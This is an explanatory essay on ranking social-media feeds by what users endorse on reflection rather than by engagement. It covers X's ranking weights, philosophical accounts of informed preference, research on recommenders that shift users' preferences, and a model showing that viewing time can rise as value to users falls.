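# Ranking feeds by what users endorse on reflection: objectives and measurement

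## How feeds are ranked and what the alternative objectives would change

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user. Social networks, news aggregators, streaming services and online shops use them. The main difference from a search engine is that the user usually doesn't have to type a query. On a social network, the result is the feed, the column of posts a person scrolls through. Most feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time the platform expects each post to draw.

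Many critics want platforms to rank by some measure of long-term value to users rather than engagement, and according to WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, some people who work for the platforms agree. But the software needs a numerical target, which objecting to engagement does not provide. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news recommender that should not promote false information. That rule is sound, but it doesn't specify which true stories to put first.

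### From candidates to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in detail, so we use its "For You" feed as an example. Each time a user opens the app, X searches for candidate posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version of the code from the finished timeline back to its inputs and found that this search gathers about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 other sources, which search accounts the user doesn't follow for posts that match the user's interests. Filters then remove duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old and posts the user has already seen.

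For each remaining candidate, a model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions. The description that X (2026) published with its newer code lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo and lingering on the post. The four negative actions are choosing "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. The model learns from the user's own history of engagement. Its predictions for a post don't depend on which other candidates are in the pool.

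The system then has fifteen numbers per post and needs one. It gets there with a value formula, a weighted sum of the predictions:

score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

where P stands for probability. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the two kinds of number in this sum have different standing. A prediction is a forecast, and engineers can check it against what users go on to do. A weight sets how much a reaction is worth, which is a judgement by the platform.

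Those judgements change often. After the first release in 2023, Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter stored the weights separately from the code because its engineers adjusted them so frequently. That year a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5 and a predicted like 0.5, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. The 2025 code contained 30 weights, all with a default of zero, so outsiders could see which reactions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. In August 2026 X published working values. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. These may already be out of date, since Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM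 UPDATE*, one user's unofficial reading of a later release, puts the like at 0.708.

In the August figures, the weight on reports multiplies the probability that this viewer will report the post, not the number of people who have reported it. X's developers added a note the next day to correct some readers who had concluded that a single report cancels out 468 likes. Because a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, the typical report term is less than half the size of the typical like term, despite its much larger weight.

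The last stage is re-ranking. Sorting by score alone could fill the screen with one author or one subject, so X reduces the score of an author's second and later posts, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and moves similar posts apart. This makes the feed more varied at a slightly lower total score. The system then adds advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. X still keeps parts of the system private, including the models that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

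Narayanan called the 2023 design a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use, so its outline applies to other feeds, though its weights do not.

### An invented example

Suppose a platform scores posts with a formula simple enough to calculate by hand. The formula, posts and numbers here are invented.

score = P(like) + 10 × P(reply) + 0.01 × expected seconds of viewing

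Post A is a quarrel between strangers. Post B is a guide to repairing a dripping tap, written by a friend of the user. For A, the model predicts a 0.05 probability of a like, a 0.08 probability of a reply and 40 seconds of viewing. For B, it predicts a 0.10 probability of a like, a 0.01 probability of a reply and 25 seconds of viewing.

| | From likes | From replies | From viewing time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
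| Post A, the quarrel | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Post B, the repair guide | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The quarrel ranks first with nearly three times the guide's score, although the user is twice as likely to like the guide. Replies account for most of the gap. Their weight of ten is realistic, since X's August values also weight a reply ten times as heavily as a like.

Even with the reply weight cut to zero, the quarrel still ranks above the guide, 0.45 to 0.35, because people look at it for longer. If the other two weights stay as they are, the guide overtakes it only when a like counts for more than seventeen times its present value, and a platform that made this change would fill its feed with whatever collects easy likes. None of the three predictions indicates whether the user was glad to have read either post. The formula would give the guide the same 0.45 even if it had saved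 the user the cost of a plumber.

Li and Gao found a similar limit. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation, calibrated it against posts about the 2024 US election, and measured how much exposure went to posts linking to low-credibility sources. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of such posts, and sometimes increased it. Holding back a post's score until the model predicted enough replies and quotations worked better in the simulation. Li and Gao class replies and quotations as thoughtful engagement because they take effort. Their data give this some support, since among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with low-credibility posts and 46.4% with high-credibility ones. But Post A would easily meet that threshold, because people also put effort into quarrels. Even if such a rule reduces exposure to low-credibility sources,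 it cannot be relied on to find what users are glad to have seen.

### Engagement and three kinds of preference

Strictly, engagement is user behaviour that a platform records and counts, whether or not it reflects what users want. Revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what the person does. Work on recommenders often uses the two terms for the same data. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a game-theoretic study, describes revealed preferences that a system infers from watch time, views, likes and comments, and notes that these interactions can also be characterised as "engagement". *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says the dominant way of evaluating recommenders treats behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. On that view, a user who spent 40 seconds on a quarrel wanted to see it.

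Early recommender systems relied on stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the Usenet discussion forums in the mid-1990s, asked readers to rate items with a single keystroke, and Netflix at first relied on star ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, explains that designers turned to clicks and purchases because it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched. On this account, designers switched because behavioural data was more plentiful, which does not make it a better measure of what people want.

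A reflective preference is one that a person forms by considering their goals, their values and how they use their time. It differs from a stated preference in that the person may not be able to express it on demand. Somebody who marks the quarrel "interesting" has stated a preference in about a second. Looking back over the week, the same person might wish they had spent the evening on the tap, or might decide that they learned something from the quarrel about a grievance they had never taken seriously. Reflection does not always favour the improving post over the noisy one, and a person may still want a good joke however long they think about it.

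*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that users' behaviour often does not track their reflective preferences well enough to stand in for them. In its account, when people make many quick choices, their clicks disproportionately reflect fast, emotional responses, and a model trained on those clicks learns to predict what people react to.

### What the alternatives would observe

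Three other objectives have been proposed to replace or supplement engagement. All four differ in what evidence they need, whose judgement counts, and when that judgement is made.

| Objective | What the platform observes | Who judges | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Clicks, likes, replies, shares, viewing time | The platform, which infers value from behaviour and sets the weights | During the visit |
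| Endorsement on reflection | Users' answers about whether content was worthwhile | The user | After the user has had time to consider, from minutes to weeks |
| Trusted relationships | Who wrote or passed on the item, and how the user stands to them | The people the user trusts, and the user in choosing them | Largely before the item appears |
| Trust over the long run | Whether users rely on the feed, and how well it serves those who do | The user, with some outside check | Over months and years |

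Endorsement on reflection is a user's judgement that seeing a piece of content was worthwhile, made after considering their goals and what the content did for them. A platform with this objective might ask a user a few days later whether a repair guide had been useful. It cannot ask about every post, so it has to predict most of the answers, which it can add to the value formula as another term. Much of the pipeline could stay as it is, but it would now predict the user's judgement as well as their next action.

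Ranking by trusted relationships uses evidence that exists before the user has seen either post, in this case that a friend wrote Post B and strangers wrote Post A. The relevant measure is closeness, or how near two people feel to each other in real life, rather than how often they interact online. A person can exchange more replies in a month with an opponent than with a sister, so if the platform estimated closeness by counting replies, it would again favour quarrels. Even if the estimate were correct, a close friend could still pass on a rumour, or a guide to a tap that the user does not own.

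Ranking for long-run trust means assessing a source or a whole feed rather than a single post. Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a source or feed, while trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. Users can trust a feed that isn't trustworthy, so asking them whether they trust it doesn't show whether they should. Counting how many users return doesn't help much either, because people also return out of habit. Trust also takes time to develop. If a user has come to rely on a feed after six months, no single post caused that, and a formula that scores posts one at a time has no obvious way to account for it. Partnership on AI makes a related complaint about item-by-item scoring, which can fill the top ten places with stories on one subject, each worthwhile alone. The project WIRED describes at least works on a longer timescale. In it, outside researchers and Meta employees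 together change the ranking of Facebook's feed for volunteers, in response to their feedback over several months.

These objectives can conflict with one another as well as with engagement. A user may trust their brother and still decide that most of his daily jokes were a waste of time. The same user may find a long article by a stranger worth the time it took to read.

### Forethought's sketch of an aligned recommender

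Forethought's *Design Sketches*, a research note of 29 January 2026, describes a possible feed designed mainly around endorsement, which it calls an "aligned recommender system". The feed should still be engaging in the moment, but users should also be "happy about having viewed" it weeks later.

The system would draw on several kinds of evidence about each user. People would rate items a few days after seeing them, according to whether the content now seemed worthwhile. The system would still use behaviour to identify what a user is naturally drawn to. It would also track which items led to others that the user valued and which led to things that felt empty. Occasional interviews would bring out more considered views. Users could steer the feed at any time with requests in ordinary language, such as "I need something light but not mindless". Forethought wants these sources to balance one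 another, because a system that optimises hard for any single measure tends to find ways of raising it that do the user no good.

One item on the list is for the system to learn when a user would endorse doing something else altogether, such as chores, a walk or a nap. An ordinary value formula has no counterpart to this, because a ranking always puts some post first, even when it would be best to show nothing.

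Forethought labels the piece a rough research note and expects that data of any kind on what users would endorse might be hard to get. People may also struggle to understand what they want from the content they consume, or to judge afterwards which pieces were useful to them. This is a more serious problem than scarce data, because a platform can pay for more answers, but more answers won't correct the error if people misremember what helped them. A good system also needs plenty of data about long-term preferences, and collecting that data may require a good system to begin with.

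Forethought's proposed solution is to interview some users in depth and use the results to anchor models that predict endorsement from more plentiful data. It also suggests starting with people who want the product badly enough to tolerate clumsy questions. That seems a sensible way to launch a product, but people so unhappy with their current feeds may not want what other users want. Forethought thinks a basic version is already possible but that doing the job reliably might be beyond the AI models of early 2026, and it expects resistance from platforms that depend on advertising. It offers a design but no trial, so the sketch is evidence that such a feed is conceivable, but not that users would be happier with it.

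Users rate posts a few days after viewing them, but the goal is satisfaction weeks later. A user's opinion of a post can change in between, and the note does not say which opinion should count when the two conflict.

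## Deciding what counts as endorsement on reflection

Forethought's sketch left open which opinion should count when a user changes their mind about a post. A platform that ranks by endorsement has to decide this before it measures anything. It also has to decide how long after viewing to ask, what the user should know when they answer, and whether to ask about one item, an evening of use or several months of use.

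Whether a user endorses what they watched can depend on what the platform asks about, when it asks, and what the user knows by then. Suppose Ruth, an invented user, spends an evening watching two hundred short comic videos. If the platform asks about any one of them, she says it was worth half a minute. If it asks about the whole evening, she says she would rather have phoned her sister. Her answers are consistent because each video took very little time, but together they took up the time she could have spent on the call. A month later she has forgotten nearly all of them, but a sketch about a family fighting over a will prompted her to write her own will, and she now calls the evening well spent. If she then learned that the sketch had got the law wrong, she might change her mind again.

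### Desires about desires

The best-known philosophical account of endorsement comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, as when Ruth wishes she felt like going to bed. For Frankfurt, the most important kind of second-order desire is the second-order volition. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines this as wanting a particular desire to be your will, meaning the desire that produces your action.

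Frankfurt illustrates this with two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, but takes the drug anyway. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should move him. The unwilling addict lacks free will because his will is not the one he wants to have, according to Pomona College's teaching notes. The two men would look the same in a log of behaviour, since both take the drug. Similarly, a platform can't tell from viewing data whether Ruth is content to be watching at midnight or wishes she could stop.

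A well-known weakness of Frankfurt's account is that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should overrule the others. Ruth's wish to be an early sleeper might come from a magazine article she half believed. One could also ask whether she wants to have that wish, whether she wants to want that, and so on without end. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt shifted in later articles towards asking which of these desires a person identifies with wholeheartedly. That may be a better account of endorsement, but it is harder to turn into something a platform could observe.

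The account also leaves a lot of content undecided. Ruth probably has no view about whether she should want to see another picture of a friend's dog. Ranking by expected enjoyment seems reasonable in such cases, because the user has no second-order desire for the platform to override.

### What a better-informed user would want

Second-order desires can rest on mistakes, so other philosophers have tied a person's good to what that person would want if they knew more. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of these theories to the intuitions that nothing can be good for a person unless it is connected to what could move them, and that fully informed motivations are better than uninformed ones.

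Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test of desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and the desires that survive count as rational. Brandt excluded praise, blame, rewards and the influence of prestigious people so that only the facts could change a desire.

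In his 1986 essay *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton imagines a version of a person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. He calls this version A+. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

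Railton asks what A+ would advise A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself, and this difference matters for a recommender. He points out that A+ would presumably want no more information for himself, since he already has it all. A feed built for an all-knowing Ruth would therefore contain no news or repair guides, but an all-knowing Ruth advising the real one could still recommend both.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare possible lives, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives, such as Sobel's example of life in an Amish community, feel as they do partly because the people living them have never known anything else. If the adviser samples lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how the later ones feel, and a different order might produce a different ranking. If the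 adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, those memories may not form a single stable point of view.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a further problem about authority. Anyone who could take in that much information would have to be very different from the original person. Murphy (1999) worries that such a transformed agent's desires would not be normative for the actual one. Ruth could reasonably ask why she should defer to someone so different from her.

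Railton anticipated part of this. If A+ finds several options equally appealing, he says, then several things are equally good for A, which is no problem for the theory. He also thinks there are fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change if a few of their beliefs changed. If Lonnie learned what the milk would do, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long series of such small corrections might lead to A+, if their order makes no difference. Railton admits that this is a big "if", and Sobel attacks this assumption with his sampling argument. Railton also replies that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do, so settling everything A+ believes might largely settle what A+ wants.

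Murphy doesn't regard the objections as decisive, but takes them as a reason to reconsider whether desire-based theories of well-being need a hypothetical adviser at all. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what the informed self could reliably convey to you limits what it could reasonably want for you. The dispute continues, and Zhuang (2025) raises a new objection to Railton in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

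Sobel's and Rosati's arguments look strong as objections to ranking whole lives, but a recommender has an easier task. To judge the sketch about the will, it has to determine whether Ruth would still be glad she saw it if she knew about the legal error. Railton's claim that there are definite answers is most plausible for small changes in belief like this one. A designer can therefore replace the all-knowing adviser with a short list of facts the user should have, such as whether the item was accurate, who paid for it and how long it took. Even then, the measurement isn't neutral, because, as Railton notes, merely reflecting on preferences tends to affect the preferences a person expresses.

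### Memory as a judge

If the platform waits before asking, Ruth can take into account what a video led to, but she also has to remember what watching it was like. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced utility from remembered utility. Experienced utility is how good or bad each moment feels, added up over the episode. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the episode to have been.

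Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues showed in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993) how far people's memory of an experience can diverge from the experience itself. Each of 32 men held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, each held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The longer trial involved all the pain of the shorter one plus more, yet 22 of the men (69%) chose to repeat the longer one. The usual explanation is that people judge a past episode mostly by its most intense moment and its end, and very little by its length.

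If feeds work the same way, a platform could raise its ratings without improving the time users spend on it. It could save a delightful video for the end of a dull hour, or add ten slightly less dull minutes at the end. The experiment involved a small group and a minute or so of pain, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for scrolling. But the length of time spent is a large part of what people regret about feeds, and it seems to be what they remember worst. A platform could compensate by showing users the length of a session before asking them to rate it.

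The later judgement is still useful. If videos were scored only by Ruth's enjoyment from moment to moment, the sketch about the will would score no higher than the videos on either side of it. Endorsement also depends on what content did for the user, and Ruth can take the will she wrote into account only if she is asked later. The best delay depends on what the content is for. Users can judge a joke within minutes, but they need to try a repair before they can judge the guide to it.

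### When the feed changes the judge

Waiting months raises a different problem, because the feed may have changed what Ruth wants in the meantime. Railton defines a person's good at a particular time and sets aside how their interests evolve. Designers of a recommender can't set this aside, because the recommender may be one of the causes of the change in interests.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences could shift with what the recommender showed them. Users engaged more with items that closely matched their preferences. The researchers made users with certain preferences more predictable, so that a system could gain engagement by shifting people towards those preferences. They compared a recommender that maximised engagement at each step with one that used reinforcement learning,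 or learning by trial and error, to maximise engagement over the whole run.

The researchers scored the recommended items against the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they had started with, and the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, which approximated having no recommender. They also trained a long-run system that was rewarded for doing well on all three.

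| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, rewarded on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-run system did best when judged by the standards users held after it had shaped them, but worst when judged by their earlier standards. The modified system did much better on the other two measures, as expected, since it was trained on them. Its engagement was about 30% lower than the ordinary long-run system's and 8% lower than the short-sighted one's, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

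They also tested whether a platform could detect such shifts without observing users' preferences directly. A model trained only on what users had been shown and what they had chosen still rated the modified long-run systems above the unmodified ones. This suggests that a platform might be able to check a new recommender before releasing it. However, the researchers deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation, and their method assumes a known link between preferences and choices. The result shows that the problem can arise, but does not estimate how much real feeds change people.

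Better measurement would not settle which preferences a system should serve when a person's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) poses this problem for a designer who knows those preferences perfectly, including how they will change. In one example, Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100.

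Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. If it converts him, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so it comes out ahead over three or more steps. Judging everything by Bob's final preferences is worse, because the converted Bob approves of the step that converted him, and the system therefore gains from converting him even in a single step. Judging by his initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he begins to have doubts.

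Carroll and colleagues argue that the intuition to trust the original Bob comes from the story, since the same numbers could also fit a change that most people would welcome. For example, Bob might dread physiotherapy and later value it. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so a designer can't use it to decide which Bob is right.

They propose letting the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. In the conspiracy example, the system would then do nothing. They compare eight objectives in all and conclude that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

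### A formal definition and a hard case

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give reflective endorsement a formal definition. They write τ for a trajectory, the full history of a person's circumstances, beliefs and preferences together with what the AI system did and how it presented things. They write θ_T for the person's preferences at the final time T. The system meets the condition if

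D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D is the person's dissatisfaction with the whole history, judged from their final preferences, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. D is high if the person, looking back, would prefer some readily available change to what happened, and low if they stand by it.

This works well for Ruth's evening of videos because it covers the whole evening, including the phone call she didn't make. It also allows for content that she found difficult at the time but later values. The result depends on the choice of T, so the same feed could pass in June and fail in December. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and suggest requiring endorsement over a period instead. They leave open how to find out what D is, which parts of the history count as changeable, and how to combine a person's short-term wants with their longer-term values.

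Suppose that in January Ruth wants repair guides and news of her friends, and dislikes watching strangers quarrel. The feed shows her slightly more quarrels every week. On a scale from 0 to 1, her liking for them starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.02 a week, reaching 0.6 after 25 weeks. In June she looks back and is glad that the feed showed her what people are really like. She would change nothing, so D is zero and the feed passes, even though she would have been appalled in January. A system optimized to reduce D can do so either by improving the feed or by persuading Ruth to like what it shows her, and the definition counts both as success.

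Kanwal and Tran add a limit on influence to this condition, comparing a person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline system. If Ruth's liking for quarrels would have stayed at 0.1 under the baseline, the gap grows from 0.02 in the first week to 0.5 in the twenty-fifth. They cap both the sum of these gaps and the gap at each point in time. They describe the second cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures the total distance from the baseline. In Ruth's case, capping distance works better. With a cap of 0.2, the feed breaks the rule in the eleventh week, but it would never break a true speed limit of 0.05 a week because the gap grows by only 0.02 a week.

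Another of their conditions is that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not, on average, get worse. The feed would violate this condition if Ruth had come to like quarrels because she wrongly thought they were typical of her neighbours, but not if only her taste had changed.

The limit on influence can also block welcome changes. If the feed had introduced Ruth to choral music and her love of it had grown at the same rate, the rule would have stopped that in the eleventh week too. The baseline is also hard to establish, because nobody can observe how Ruth would have turned out with a different feed. A platform would have to estimate that from other people. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing the baseline and limits involves value judgements, and suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system. Their conditions can detect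 that a user has changed a great deal, but somebody still has to decide whether the change was good.

### Whose idea of worthwhile?

This raises the suspicion that what designers call "reflection" is just their own taste. The standard examples add to the suspicion, since almost everyone already agrees that the addict would be better off without the drug. Joshua Knobe, in a December 2024 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, warns that such cases mislead because, when we think a desire is bad, we tend to say that it isn't part of the person's true self, whatever the person thinks of it. A designer who looks down on comic videos may likewise assume that Ruth's true self wants to stop watching them, and keep adjusting the procedure until it produces that answer.

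On the usual view, the user sets the standard. In Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the criteria for judging a person's life must be that person's own. Railton accepts the uncomfortable consequence that some people might have a real interest in things that others find repulsive or philistine. He would rather call such things immoral or lacking in aesthetic value than deny that they could be good for anyone. A platform could follow him by keeping its rules against harmful content separate from its estimate of what users endorse. If Ruth knows the facts, has thought about it and still wants two hundred comic videos, the videos count as endorsed.

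This answers the objection to the standard, but the designer still controls the procedure. Ruth will probably give a harsher verdict if asked on Sunday morning than on Friday night, and a harsher one still if reminded of the hours she spent. One check is to ask what result would show that users endorse something the designer dislikes. If no result could show this, the procedure is measuring the designer's taste.

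A platform could put any of the following four definitions into practice. They differ mainly in which version of the user they trust.

| Definition | What counts as endorsed | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Later judgement of an item | The user says, a few days after seeing it, that it was worthwhile | It relies on memory, misses costs that build up over many items, and can count successful persuasion as a good result |
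| Informed review of a period | The user sees a record of the month, including time spent and known errors, and says it was worthwhile | It doesn't show which items deserve the credit, whoever compiles the record can steer the answer, and the feed may already have changed the user |
| Wishes stated in advance | The item fits what the user said they wanted the feed to encourage | It ties users to an earlier self who may have been mistaken, and excludes things they could not have known they would value |
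| Agreement over time | The user approved of this kind of content at the start and still does months later | It rejects real changes of mind, including ones the user is grateful for, and both judgements may rest on the same false belief |

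## Why behaviour alone does not show what users endorse

All four definitions require the platform to ask users something, and users answer few questions. Platforms already record what people watch and for how long, so inferring endorsement from those records would be much easier. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a mathematical model of how this inference fails. The platform in the model aims only to improve its users' welfare, but it misjudges that welfare because it takes long sessions as a sign that users are happy.

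### One user, two decision-makers

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. System 2 is deliberate and looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. They compare the user to a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants more chips or wants the bowl moved out of reach.

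The user goes through a stream of items one at a time. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄, the value, is what an item is worth to system 2 on average, for as long as system 2 still wants more.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 wants to continue. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
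- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user moves straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. The second phase starts when system 2 has had enough, and it continues until an item fails to appeal to system 1. It lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases gives

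expected value of a visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit. If the expected value of a visit is negative, the user stays away and the visit length is zero. The platform observes the length of a visit but not its value to the user.

### What happens when the platform maximises viewing time

Suppose Ruth uses a feed of repair videos. Each video is worth 2 to her while she still wants more, her time is worth 1 per video, and the span is 0.875. The platform runs a series of A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare the outcomes. Each new version is more moreish than the last but otherwise the same, and the platform keeps whichever version produces longer sessions.

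| Moreishness (p) | Videos per visit | Value of the visit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.889 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stops visiting | 0 |

The platform's figures improve with every test until Ruth quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this kind of quitting going "cold turkey", and they prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest exactly where a visit is worth nothing to the user. They remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users, as this result would predict.

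Some moreishness can still be good for the user, because content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that whenever the platform raises p, the value of each video rises by half as much. Ruth's visit is then worth 8 when p is zero and 9 when p is 0.5, but its value falls to zero when p reaches about 0.92. Her sessions keep getting longer as p rises, so the platform would raise p well past the best point for her without noticing.

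The mismatch can also arise without impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. Padding is an example of the second case. Suppose nobody watches on impulse, so p is zero. Ruth watches two videos of a concise guide to fixing a tap, which has a value of 5 per video and a span of 0.5, and the guide is worth 8 to her. She watches five videos of a padded series with a value of 2 and a span of 0.8, but the series is worth only 5 to her. The platform would choose the padded series, which is worth less to her even though she deliberately chose to watch every part.

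Kleinberg and colleagues also extend the model to platforms that let users choose from a menu of items. A longer menu gives system 2 better options but is also more likely to tempt system 1. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of triggering an impulse, a menu of five has a 67% chance. Maximising engagement therefore tends to make menus too long, though the researchers also found a case where it makes the menu too short.

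### Two feeds with identical records

Now suppose Ruth has a second feed, in which strangers quarrel. It has the same value of 2 and time cost of 1 as the repair feed. The repair feed has a span of 0.875 and a moreishness of 0.5, while the quarrel feed has a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.875.

| | Videos she wanted | Videos after she had had enough | Total watched | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
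| Repair feed | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 − 1 = +7 |
| Quarrel feed | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 − 7 = −5 |

If Ruth foresaw the −5, she would never open the quarrel feed. She might still arrive through a link from a friend, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat as a visit that system 2 had no chance to refuse. She might also underestimate how hard it will be to stop, although the model assumes that users predict this correctly. A feed can also waste most of her time while remaining just worth visiting. If each quarrel were worth 5 to her while she wanted it, the whole visit would be worth +1, so she would choose to make it. She would still watch nine videos, but get only a seventh of the value she gets from nine repair videos.

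Recording more sessions wouldn't help the platform tell the feeds apart, because both produce the same distribution of session lengths, not just the same average. The length of a session depends on the total of two waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, and swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of that total. In both feeds, for example, one session in sixteen ends after a single video. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different answers to a question would produce exactly the same data.

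Real platforms record much more than session length, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete behavioural data can't reveal what a person wants without further assumptions. They imagine an observer who can already predict everything a person will do. The observer tries to divide this behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Ruth's evenings of quarrels could therefore mean that she loves quarrels and chooses well, or that she hates them and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.

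Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the observer's problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation that is about as simple as the original and predicts the same behaviour. Nothing in the record rules out the reversed explanation of Ruth's behaviour. We reject it because of what we already believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and conclude that any method of inferring preferences needs some.

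The argument also applies to survey answers, since answering a question is behaviour too. A platform that relies on surveys has to assume that people mean what they say, which seems safer than assuming that they want whatever they watch.

### Information that would separate the feeds

Under the assumptions of the Kleinberg model, even a small survey would distinguish Ruth's two feeds. Suppose the platform sometimes asks her at the end of a session how worthwhile it was. After one video, her answer is the same for both feeds, because she wanted that video. After nine, the model implies that she wanted on average 7.7 of them in the repair feed but only 2.3 in the quarrel feed, so the session was worth about +6.5 in the first and −4.5 in the second. Her ratings would therefore rise with session length in the repair feed and fall in the quarrel feed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally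 that, for long enough sessions, value rises with length if the span is greater than the moreishness and falls if it is smaller. The platform needs only enough answers to tell whether ratings rise or fall with session length. If they rise, it has some reason to keep using its viewing data.

The platform could also ask how long users had meant to stay. In the quarrel feed, Ruth meant to watch two videos but watched nine. This gap is a useful measure of moreishness but a poor target, because a platform could eliminate it by driving her away.

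Some behaviour is informative too. If a change lengthens sessions while fewer people visit, the feed has probably become more moreish, because people with better things to do leave first. Interface experiments can give similar evidence. A pause in the feed gives system 2 a chance to take over, so it should end many sessions in the quarrel feed and few in the repair feed. Autoplay should have the reverse effect. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish than the science videos. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that these conclusions depend on the designer being right about how a pause or autoplay affects people, which the data alone can't show.

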